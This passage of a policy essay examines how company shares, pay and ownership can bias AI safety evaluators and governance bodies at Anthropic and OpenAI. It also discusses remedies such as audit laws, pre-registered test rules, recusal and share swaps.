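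Something similar applies to Goodfire, which analyzes the inner workings of AI models. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But an evaluator that knows the company it evaluates might buy it has a conflict of interest that most pollution auditors never face. OpenAI's researchers are also the main audience for Goodfire's findings, which makes Goodfire more like a consultant than an auditor.

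Gyges's strongest point is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges wrote this before Anthropic published METR's terms. Those terms let METR publish without approval, which makes it a better check than Gyges expected, because Anthropic would look bad if it removed METR just before a critical report. But the risk of looking bad is still a weaker constraint than a legal duty. A contract that guaranteed access for three years, and required the company to publish its reasons for ending access early, would help and have few drawbacks.

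### Trustees without shares

In 2023 Anthropic also set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give some power to people with no financial stake in the company. Its five trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic shares. The trust can choose some of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic designed it to eventually choose most of them. Existing trustees pick new trustees.

Trustees without shares lose nothing if a launch is late. But they don't decide on launches, and the directors they choose could still have a conflict if the company pays its directors in shares, as many American companies do. Trustees and directors also depend on what managers tell them. Like the chief executive, a board that reads "below threshold, some test instability" won't know about the five crashed runs.

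A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust, or take away its powers, without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said in 2023 that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. The company defended the override as a safeguard in case an untested arrangement went wrong, which is reasonable, but it leaves the final say with the people the trust is supposed to restrain.

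In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita doubts that arrangements like this can withstand the pursuit of profit. He was writing after pressure from investors and staff had led OpenAI's non-profit board to reinstate Altman, despite its legal right to dismiss him. Anthropic's trustees might face similar pressure if they replaced directors over a profitable launch. There is no sign that they have tried, so the trust's influence remains untested. The company's delays of 2026 could reflect that influence or just the views of its executives.

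OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company. Altman was one of its first members in May 2024 but left that September. Under an October 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the committee can stop a release even when the model is within the company's risk thresholds, and the committee's chair can't sit on the board of the commercial company.

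On paper, OpenAI's committee has a stronger power than Anthropic's trustees, because it can act on a single launch and doesn't have to accept a "pass". It could insist on three more weeks of tests without replacing anyone. But it can do so only if it hears about the problem in time, and it doesn't seem to have publicly overruled management on a release. If OpenAI published how often the committee asked for a delay and what happened next, outsiders could judge whether the committee makes a difference.

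### Audit laws

So far, developers have mostly decided whether to admit evaluators. Illinois's SB 315 is meant to change that by requiring the largest developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Such an audit could reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but not that the framework itself was too weak. A developer that hires its own auditor can also look for a more lenient one next time, as Gujarat's factories did.

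California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, provides for a public register in which AI auditors enroll with the state, and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. A register makes it harder for a bad auditor to hide its past from new clients, but a developer could still choose the most lenient registered auditor.

The White House accord of September 2026 is less demanding. It encourages the companies that signed it to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It also covers internal controls and a board committee, but it is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and the companies choose their own evaluators. ITPro notes that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well have met the accord's terms while falling short of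 Altman's earlier pledge, which suggests that the accord set a lower standard than the company had already set for itself.

| | What it asks for | What it does about the auditor's independence |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315 | Outside audits of the largest developers | Requires an independent auditor, whom the developer retains |
| California's AB 1405 | Auditors who enroll on a public register | Helps to expose misconduct, but leaves the choice of auditor to the client |
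| White House accord | A voluntary partnership with an outside auditor or evaluator | Uses the word "independent" but relies on companies to honor it |

Financial auditing has had stricter rules since the Enron scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors of publicly traded companies from selling most consulting services to the clients they audit. It requires the lead partner on an account to change every five years, and it makes a committee of the board, rather than the managers whose accounts are under review, responsible for hiring the auditor. The client still pays, so the law falls well short of the Gujarat system. But it shows that lawmakers can write rules much more precise than a requirement to be "independent", and Congress could adapt these rules for AI without waiting for a perfect way to measure a model's danger.

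### Deciding before the results arrive

Some remedies would change how the tester's company decides without involving anyone new. The company could set its rules before the tests begin. OpenAI already does this for the scores that suggest a model may be dangerous, but the tester needed further rules. Before the first run, she could have written that she would replace any run cut short by a software crash until she had 20 complete runs, and that the company would treat the result as a fail if time ran out.

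A rule like this removes the choice that her shares might influence. Medical research offers some evidence that such rules work. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found that the treatment helped, compared with two of the 25 published later, after researchers had to register their main measure of success in advance. Other things changed over those decades, including the standard of ordinary care, so registration can't explain the whole drop. But the drop is so large that flexible methods probably helped produce some of the earlier successes.

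A rule may turn out to be wrong. It could, for example, delay a good model for weeks over a harmless software fault. The company could allow exceptions, provided that someone who owns no shares in it approves each one and the final report lists them.

It could also require the chief executive to sign a written statement of the trade-off. For the tester's launch, the statement might read: "We are launching now instead of in three weeks. Waiting would cost about $30 million in sales. The model may break into well-defended networks between 2% and 40% of the time, and our limit is 25%. We accept this risk."

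A statement like this works against ethical fading because the writer has to mention both the money and the danger. The evidence is indirect. Students who had to list the weaknesses in their own case became much less biased about the lawsuit, but nobody has tested the method on a safety decision at an AI developer. The statement takes only an afternoon to write, but it would look terrible in court after an accident, as Ford's did, so lawyers would advise the company to write something vaguer. Regulators could help by counting an honest statement in a company's favor.

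OpenAI's Safeguards Reports and its proposed safety cases cover the danger in detail but don't discuss the revenue alongside it. No leading developer seems to publish a document that covers both.

### Recusal and pay

An American federal official who owns more than $15,000 of a company's publicly traded shares must generally sell them or leave decisions about the company to someone else. The rule removes the conflict without anyone having to prove that the official would have been biased.

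If Anthropic adopted the same limit, almost nobody there could take part in a release decision. A higher limit would be more practical, but it would still exclude many of the most experienced people, who tend to have joined early and hold the most shares. People who step aside can also still influence the decision by talking informally with colleagues. Recusal therefore works best for a few roles, such as the person who approves exceptions to a test plan. A developer could fill these roles with outsiders or with staff who have sold their shares.

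The company could also change what the tester owns. If she has $5 million in company shares and swaps 90% of them for a fund that tracks the whole stock market, a 5% fall in the company's share price would cost her about $25,000 instead of $250,000. Federal officials who have to sell shares can postpone the capital gains tax by moving the money into a similar fund, and Congress could extend this to safety staff.

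The company could manage such swaps. If 100 people had enough influence over safety judgments to need one, and each held Anthropic's average of $44 million, they would exchange about $4 billion of shares, or less than 2% of what staff hold. The swap could be a much greater burden for the tester. If the company's shares then doubled while the fund stayed flat, she would be $4.5 million worse off than a colleague who kept all their shares. Good testers might move to product teams to avoid the swap, unless the company raised their salaries enough to compensate.

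Bonuses create a similar but smaller problem. A tester whose bonus depends on revenue or a launch date loses money if she asks for more time. The company could instead pay her for accuracy, as Gujarat did with its auditors. A second team would repeat some of her tests and compare the results. Paying her for each danger she found would just give her a reason to exaggerate.

In experiments on company valuations, even advisers on a fixed fee favoured their clients, which suggests that pay reform won't be enough. An AI developer that changes a tester's pay should also let her report to someone outside the team that wants the launch.

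None of the leading developers seems to have announced a recusal rule or a share swap for safety staff. Anthropic bars its trustees from owning shares and expects its evaluators not to own any, so it already accepts that shares could bias some of the people who check its work. It could start by applying either measure to the few employees who decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.
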